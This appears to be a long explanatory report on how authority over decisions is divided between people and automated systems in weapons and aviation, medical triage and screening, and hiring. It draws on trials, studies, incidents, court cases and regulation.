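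During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft did not recognise it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target and fired. They had formal authority over the decision to fire, but the software's classification largely determined it.

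The British inquiry found that the classification rule was too broad because it was based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known threat from Iraq. If such a rule mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still produce about four false alarms over 40,000 flights. If the enemy has no missiles of that kind, every alarm is false. Even a system that only advises people on whether to fire can do great harm in these conditions.

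### When an automatic takeover is worth the risk

Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that an automatic action would prevent and *F* the harm it would do if there were no danger. Acting is better when

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *L*)

If a false activation does one-thousandth as much harm as the disaster it would prevent, the machine should act even when the danger is only 0.1 per cent likely. If both do equal harm, it should act only when the danger is more than 50 per cent likely. A safe default action therefore matters as much as an accurate sensor. The table compares the systems on this basis.

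| System | Sign of danger | Harm from a false activation | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Signals from the other aircraft | Usually a brief change of altitude | Refuse if the order would endanger the aircraft |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path meets mapped terrain | Usually an interrupted manoeuvre | Override it or switch it off |
| Reactor shutdown | Several sensors cross a limit | Lost electricity | Restart after checks |
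| MCAS, original version | One sensor crosses a limit | Repeated dives, possibly near the ground | Use switches after diagnosing the fault |
| Patriot, Tornado incident | Flight path resembles a missile's | Death of a friendly crew | Hold fire, with about a minute to decide |

A narrow task makes these quantities easier to estimate. Auto GCAS has to determine whether the jet will hit the ground, which does not move or try to avoid detection. But MCAS also had a narrow task, so narrowness does not protect a system from a bad sensor or a harmful default.

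Acting late makes *q* higher, because by then most pilots who intended to pull up have done so, but it also leaves less time to correct the machine. This trade-off is reasonable for Auto GCAS, since an unnecessary climb lasts only seconds and the pilot can interrupt it. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes the pilot's ability to intervene in the requirement to do no harm. An override is most useful against an error that continues or repeats, provided the person knows how to use it, and is useless after a missile has hit its target.

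People exercise their authority over all these systems in advance. Test pilots helped decide when a fighter takes over, and ICAO decided which order a crew must follow. Those decisions deserve more scrutiny than any single emergency can receive, because one mistaken rule can cause the same failure repeatedly, as happened with Robodebt. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading and never push harder than the pilots could counteract with the control column. Boeing had years to make those changes before the first crash, far more time than the Lion Air pilots had to respond during a flight of less than a quarter of an hour.

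## Who decides in medical triage and screening?

Collision-avoidance systems hold authority because a pilot may have only seconds to act. Doctors usually have minutes or days to decide, so they could overrule a machine, but they often have too many patients to examine each one closely. Triage means ordering patients by urgency, so that someone having a stroke goes ahead of someone with a sprained wrist. Screening means testing people without symptoms to find the few who have a disease. In German breast screening, about 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time examining images of healthy breasts.

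Hospitals and clinics divide this work with software in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives a finding or a probability for every patient | Every case, with the advice in view |
| Reordering | Moves patients who seem urgent up the queue | Every case, though some later than before |
| Referral | Settles the clear cases | Only the cases the software passes on |
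| Objection | Stays silent unless it disagrees with the clinician | Every case, and again after an objection |

### Advice on every case

Advice from an automated system leaves the clinician's formal authority intact. In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people who use AI at work, a radiologist said, "We make the final call." But several experiments found that doctors gained little from such advice, even though they could ignore it when it was bad.

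In 2023 the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz, with the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when made with high confidence but reduced it when uncertain.

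The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI both read a faint shadow as pneumonia, their agreement adds little evidence, but a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent becomes too confident. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

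Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a similar result from written cases. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult diagnoses. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Advice works better in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. Sánchez suggests that advice works better here because doctors can check it more easily. They can look again at a marked spot within seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No study has tested this explanation directly, though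 it fits both results.

### Changing the order of the queue

A clinician still sees every patient when software only reorders the queue, but delay can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. Suppose 60 head scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read. A scan in the middle of the queue waits about two and a half hours. If the software detects a bleed and moves the scan to the front, the radiologist reads it at once. If it misses the bleed and moves the scan to the back, the wait is nearly five hours.

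A trial at four American stroke centres tested software that looks for a blocked artery on a scan and immediately alerts the treatment team. According to Sánchez, the software shortened the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes among 243 treated patients. The trial was too small to determine whether they recovered better.

In emergency departments, automated systems are usually compared with a nurse who assigns each arriving patient an urgency level. Nurses often get this wrong. Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and judged that staff had rated 3.3 per cent of patients as less urgent than they were and 28.9 per cent as more urgent. Staff had placed about a third of the patients who later needed a life-saving intervention below the top two of the five urgency levels.

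Language models do well on part of triage. Christopher Williams and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the histories of two emergency patients at a time and asked which patient was more urgent. It chose correctly for 89 per cent of 10,000 pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 was right 88 per cent of the time and a doctor was right 86 per cent of the time. However, another doctor had already questioned these patients and written down what mattered. A triage nurse has to obtain that information, sometimes from a person who is confused or speaks another language.

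When chatbots tell people at home whether to seek care, no nurse is involved. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication that can kill within a day or so, it recommended an appointment in the next 24 to 48 hours. Newer models may do better, but the patient still formally decides whether to go to hospital and has no way to check the chatbot's advice.

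The patient also decides what to tell the chatbot. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. When given the full scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 45 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual methods. A model that is accurate when given all the details can therefore miss an emergency if the user leaves out a symptom such as a stiff neck.

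### Deciding the clear cases

Referral gives the software real authority over the cases it finds easy and leaves the rest to a person.

Christian Leibig and colleagues (2022) used mammograms (breast X-rays) from the German screening programme to simulate a system that accepted an AI's answer where the AI was confident and the radiologist's everywhere else. The system used the AI's answer for about 63 per cent of the examinations. On images from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, it found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologists had, and wrongly flagged 1 percentage point fewer of the healthy women. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but it improved the combined result because the cases it was confident about differed from those the radiologists found easy.

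CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google presented in 2023, learns when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to a clinician. It compares the AI's past confidence scores with the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses to find the scores at which the AI was more reliable than the clinicians. It doesn't need the image, so a hospital can add it to an AI bought from someone else. On historical British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by about two-thirds.

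Both results come from old records, which show what radiologists decided without the software. Sweden's MASAI trial tested a cautious version of the idea on women attending screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, according to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious spots and gave a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images. The AI therefore controlled the number of readers, but a radiologist still read every examination. About 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

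The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the double-reading group, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a system misses fewer dangerous ones, because the extra cancers could be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, and the upper end is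 just within the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had set as their limit. The trial shows that halving the human reading of most scans did not cause many more missed cancers, but leaves open whether the AI prevented any. The share of cancers found at screening was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

In the MASAI trial, software scored women by how likely they were to have cancer, and those with higher scores got more human attention. A second radiologist is more likely to change the result for these women. A missed cancer is about as serious for a woman with a low score as for one with a high score, so the trial was not applying the common rule that human control should grow with the stakes.

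### How much the last human look is worth

Germany's PRAIM study gives an idea of what would happen if no radiologist looked at the clear cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for about 462,000 women at 12 sites. Software made by the Berlin company Vara tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal", but radiologists still read them. Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software, and in 5.7 per 1,000 when neither did.

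The radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred it for the easy examinations. The researchers had to correct for this statistically, and Vara's staff helped write the study, so its comparison of the two groups is weaker evidence than MASAI's. The study's count of what happened to the examinations tagged "normal" does not depend on that correction.

The AI group included 154,891 of these examinations. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women for more tests and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 6 among the other women in the group. If two radiologists each spend the average 39 seconds on such an examination, they spend almost 170 hours reading for each cancer found.

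Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had closed all the "normal" cases by itself, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. However, the cancers in the 20 women would have been missed. A programme that accepts this has to be confident that radiologists will find more cancers with the hours they save.

Such a programme also has to check that its score threshold still divides the work between the AI and the radiologists as intended. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography AI in the background on 9,266 current cases, its scores were distributed differently from those in the historical data, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. Under the old threshold, the division of work would have changed without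 anyone deciding that it should.

### A second reader that objects

PRAIM's software also had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without seeing which areas the AI had flagged as suspicious. If the radiologist found nothing wrong but the AI had rated the images highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. This order matters because people who see a wrong suggestion first often follow it.

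The alert appeared for 2,233 of about 261,000 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only later rounds of screening can show how many of those women had cancer. About one alert in eleven led to a diagnosis, which is a good result given that alerts interrupted radiologists in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

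An AI reader can also raise its objection with a radiologist other than the one who made the decision. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes Hungarian clinics where the AI reviewed mammograms after the usual two readings and sent suspicious ones to another radiologist. The extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. This arrangement spares radiologists from judging objections to their own work but adds to the total workload.

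Automated tools now also flag concerns during ordinary consultations. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to a language model and displays a green, yellow or red light. The officer can ignore a yellow light but has to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing. The officer makes the final decision in every case.

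Penda needed several attempts to make this useful. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the first version gave advice only on request, and officers used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks the notes each time the officer moves on from an important field.

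Staff of Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model, compared 39,849 visits and found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who read the notes. A team led by outside researchers then ran a randomised trial with 103 officers and more than 9,000 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

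The officers' use of their authority may explain part of this. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The panel considered their response justified in 28 per cent. Another reason is that most patients recover from a cough or fever whatever the clinic does, so there are few failures to prevent.

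An average can also hide rare but important cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri credited the tool with helping her, and said that on any other day she would have missed the sound and the child would have gone home.

### Misses and false alarms

Letting either reader raise an alarm produces different errors from requiring both to agree. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each detect 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag 5 per cent of healthy women, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer.

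| Who can send a woman for more tests | Cancers found | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader alone | 58 | 969 |
| Only both readers together | 38 | 25 |

Either reader should be able to raise an alarm when the next step is a second look at the images. The extra false alarms do little harm in that case, but they would be intolerable if the next step were surgery.

In German breast screening, one suspicious radiologist is enough to call a conference, but the conference has to agree before it recalls the woman. Of every 1,000 women in the PRAIM study's AI group, 124 went to a conference, 44 came back for more tests, 11 received a recommendation for a biopsy and 6 had cancer. More invasive steps require more evidence and more agreement. Software that only flags possible mistakes fits near the start of this sequence, where it can prevent a missed cancer and people can still stop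 a false alarm.

The opposite power, to dismiss a case, is more dangerous because nobody reviews the case of a woman whom the software has cleared by itself. Software should have this power only if its miss rate is very low or the patient will soon be tested again.

Alarms can still miss cases and waste staff time. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez recounts that when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected a third of the cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Staff had to answer about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis, and could easily learn to ignore them.

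Detecting a real cancer can also harm the patient. In PRAIM, more than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes dangerous, so some of those women may have had surgery they did not need. This is a reason to keep people in charge of treatment even where software is better at detection, since the patient and doctor can choose to watch a small tumour rather than remove it.

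In an emergency department, the same reasoning suggests that software could move a patient up the queue by itself but would need a nurse's agreement to move one down. But each patient who moves up makes others wait longer. Staff already rate more than a quarter of patients too urgently, and if software added more such ratings, a place at the top of the queue would soon no longer indicate who most needs to be seen first.

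### Better than doctors in simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, also presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), that casts doubt on whether doctors have something to add in diagnosis, as these arrangements assume. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with little information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was right in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from a medical journal, compared with 36 per cent for doctors with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

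The gap is too large to dismiss, and the system also did well on the emergency cases, so its skill is not limited to rare ones. But the doctors worked alone, whereas in hospital they would have sent many of the complex cases to specialists. The simulation also ended with the diagnosis, so it did not test treatment or whether the patient recovered.

The simulation also left out much of the work of getting reliable information. In a simulated case, the answer to each question is already written down, and the only cost of obtaining it is the notional price of a test. A real patient may forget which pills they take, or say that the pain is mild because they want to go home. The Oxford experiment suggests how much accuracy can be lost when people have to supply the information. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its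 assessments with those of doctors.

A diagnostic score also doesn't include the cost of real tests. Xi (2026) reported in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those doctors recommended. MAI-DxO's developers have tried to address this with a cheaper version, which still scored 81 per cent on the complex cases.

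### Deciding without a clinician

A few automated systems already make screening decisions alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one that photographs the eyes of people with diabetes and looks for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. If the system detects more than mild damage, the clinic sends the patient to an eye specialist. If not, the patient returns in a year. In the main trial of 900 people, the system found 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it.

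The automated system that screens for retinopathy misses about one case in eight. That miss rate would be unacceptable for heart attacks, but retinopathy usually advances slowly, so the next annual test gives a second chance to detect it. A false alarm leads to one appointment with a specialist. The system has full authority over who sees the specialist, but the specialist makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

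Utah has gone further by letting software make a treatment decision. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The limits define what its makers and the state regard as low risk:

- The AI can renew 192 drugs, and only for patients to whom a clinician has already prescribed them. It cannot start a treatment.
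- Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.
- The list leaves out controlled substances, drugs for pain and attention disorders, and injections, as techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026) reports.
- The software checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to renew, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician.
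- Doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

The pilot was still in this reviewed phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the first five months' results. The AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Without review, about six of every 100 requests would therefore have led to a renewal that a doctor did not endorse. The sample is small, and the reviewers work for Doctronic. The agreement rate is also not a measure of accuracy, since a doctor might object to a harmless renewal or agree to a risky one.

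Utah's pilot divides authority mainly by drug, but the risk of a renewal also depends on the patient. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, can become dangerous if the kidneys fail. A patient may not notice the decline, so an interview could miss it when a recent blood test would show it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's medical record. It compared the benefits of access with the information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription, which is often less than the full record. That is a fair standard for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but because the AI can read a record in a second, there is less reason for it to go without one.

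*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article in which the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly equals or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that people must still be accountable for treatment, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances and answer for the risk. Under that principle, the retinopathy system is acceptable and Utah's prescription renewals are not, even if the renewals do less harm. The principle is easier to defend for a choice between surgery and waiting than for a 90-day renewal of a pill the patient has taken for ten years.

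Utah has also changed who answers for a mistake. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The clinicians who oversee medical licensing in the state say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

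## Who decides in hiring when software screens the applicants?

Few large employers have someone read every job application, whereas in most breast-screening programmes a radiologist looks at every image. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them by comparing each résumé with the job description, and a recruiter reads the top 50, interviews some and hires one. The recruiter has rejected 49 people, and the other 950 were rejected because of their rank, without anyone reading their applications.

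The recruiter may have the right to open the other 950 files, but reading them at three minutes each would take more than 47 hours. The recruiter therefore has formal authority over every rejection but real authority over only about one in twenty.

The employer has little reason to notice if the ranking is poor. Suppose 20 applicants would do the job very well, and the software puts 12 of them in the top 50. The recruiter can still hire an excellent person and will never learn about the other eight. A wrongful rejection costs the employer almost nothing as long as another good applicant remains, but it may cost the applicant months of wages. An employer that counts only its own costs when applying the referral rule will therefore review too few rejections.

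Rejections can also be connected across employers. If 100 employers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of shortlisting someone, the chance that none does is only 0.6 per cent. But if all 100 use the same software and it marks the person down for the same reason, applying to all of them may give the person little more chance of being shortlisted than applying to one.

Software can also influence the criteria for a job before anyone applies. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, yet AI was helping to define job qualifications, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates had said. The interviews cover a small group describing its own work, so they can't show how common this is. But a recruiter who asks a chatbot to list the requirements for a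 job has shared the power to decide what the employer is looking for, often without thinking of it as a decision.

### When managers overrule the score

One remedy for a bad ranking is to let managers overrule it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies this at 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers had correlated with their later performance. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

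After a site introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. This was useful because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. They compared managers at the same site who had similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. Sites with many exceptions also gained less from the test. At a site with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average, the test lengthened stays by only about 9 per cent.

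Managers may make exceptions because they meet applicants and notice things a questionnaire misses. If that were their only reason, the managers who made more exceptions should have hired better people. Some applicants they passed over were hired at the same site in a later month, so the two groups can be compared directly. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer than such reds. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4 per cent and could be chance. Managers also did not seem to be trading long service for faster work, because in the firms that measured output per hour, it was no higher where managers made more exceptions.

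The study was not a randomised experiment. It also had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had declined would appear to have made an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it.

The managers' reply is stronger for other kinds of work. The jobs in this study were simple and done alone, and the managers who hired for them generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues point to research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures had missed. An employer can find out whether its managers' exceptions help by recording each one and checking a year later how those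 people have done.

### Software that conducts the interview

An employer can also automate the interview while leaving the hiring decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

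Recruiters made offers to 87 of every 1,000 applicants after human interviews and to 97 after AI interviews. Applicants in the AI group were 17 per cent more likely to get the job and still be in it after a month. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about half of the firm's own recruiters had predicted that people interviewed by AI would be less likely to stay.

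The AI covered more topics on average and followed the interview guide more consistently, which gave recruiters more relevant information. When deciding, recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test if they had not conducted the interview. The result may not extend to jobs with less structured interviews, and a month is a short time to judge an employee. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that had taken part.

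In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared software and people as judges of job applicants. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked many of the applicants to record answers to set questions, with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews.

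The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants would have found a job a year later and how senior it would be. A shortlist based on the AI's scores also had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their view of the first answer influenced how they marked the rest.

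This is evidence against assuming that people are better at judging character or potential. But success in the labour market differs from performance in a particular job, and it depends partly on other employers' decisions. If those employers used similar software, the AI's scores may partly have predicted how other AI tools would score the same applicants.

Many applicants also refused to take part. Only 40 per cent completed a recorded interview, compared with 68 per cent of those invited to a live online one and 85 per cent of a control group that only had to confirm its interest. It made little difference whether a person or software would score the recording. By contrast, when Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants in the Philippines a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI, perhaps because it could hold a conversation. An employer that asks for recordings may therefore lose 60 per cent of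 its applicants before a person or software has assessed them.

### When people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often keep a person involved in hiring decisions to catch discrimination by the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested this safeguard on 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so a participant who was paying attention had to favour one group by choosing two of its members and one from the other.

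Participants first chose candidates without help, then saw recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Software favours white candidates | Participants favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
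| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no overall preference when choosing alone reproduced a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and corrected only a little of a severe one. The recommendations influenced even some people who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent, though the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

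The participants were not professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not appear to do better. Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the software without choosing a weaker candidate, which may have made them more willing to follow it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, who led the research, says real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

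The managers in Hoffman's study overruled a useful score too often, while the participants in Wilson's followed a biased one too closely. Both groups had the authority to disagree but lacked the information to do it well. The managers seldom learned how their hires turned out. Wilson's participants saw only a few candidates at a time, and when four candidates are equally good, any choice is defensible. The bias shows only when someone counts the choices across many vacancies, so having one more person approve each shortlist is unlikely to reveal it.

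### Who rejected Derek Mobley?

In the United States, a lawsuit against the software company Workday may help settle who is responsible when software rejects an applicant. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

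Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that claims under California law may also go ahead.

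These rulings establish that a software company can face such a claim, but no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's latest filings, from 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday wants the court to break up the group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine every job separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

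Workday adds that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. These reports are weak evidence about the software's effect, because in the example above 999 of the 1,000 applicants fail to get the job however the employer screens them. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants reached the shortlist with the feature on and off. But Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

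An applicant could be unable to hold anyone responsible if the software company says the employer decided and the employer says the software did. Connecticut has addressed the employer's side of this problem. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 employers there can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### New York's test of who decides

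New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that the software is in use.

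The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the software shortlists 40 of 600 men and 10 of 400 women, the rates are 6.7 and 2.5 per cent, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.375. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

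Employers can avoid all this by leaving the decision to a person. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer can say that its recruiter considers the score alongside experience and the interview, and gives it no extra weight. That may be true of the 50 people on the shortlist, but the other 950 were screened out on the score alone, so a strict reading would bring the tool within the law. However, the employer itself decides whether the law applies, and applicants who receive no notice don't know there is anything to dispute.

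In a 2024 paper, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted bias audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants. These counts don't show how many employers had broken the law, because an employer that considers itself exempt has nothing to publish.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one apparent violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections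 would catch employers that ignore the law, but would not affect employers that fall outside its definition.

### Giving people authority over rejections

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) recommends that companies record what a system ranked and filtered and who approved the result. It also recommends giving staff a practical way to disagree. For hiring, that means showing a person some of the 950 files.

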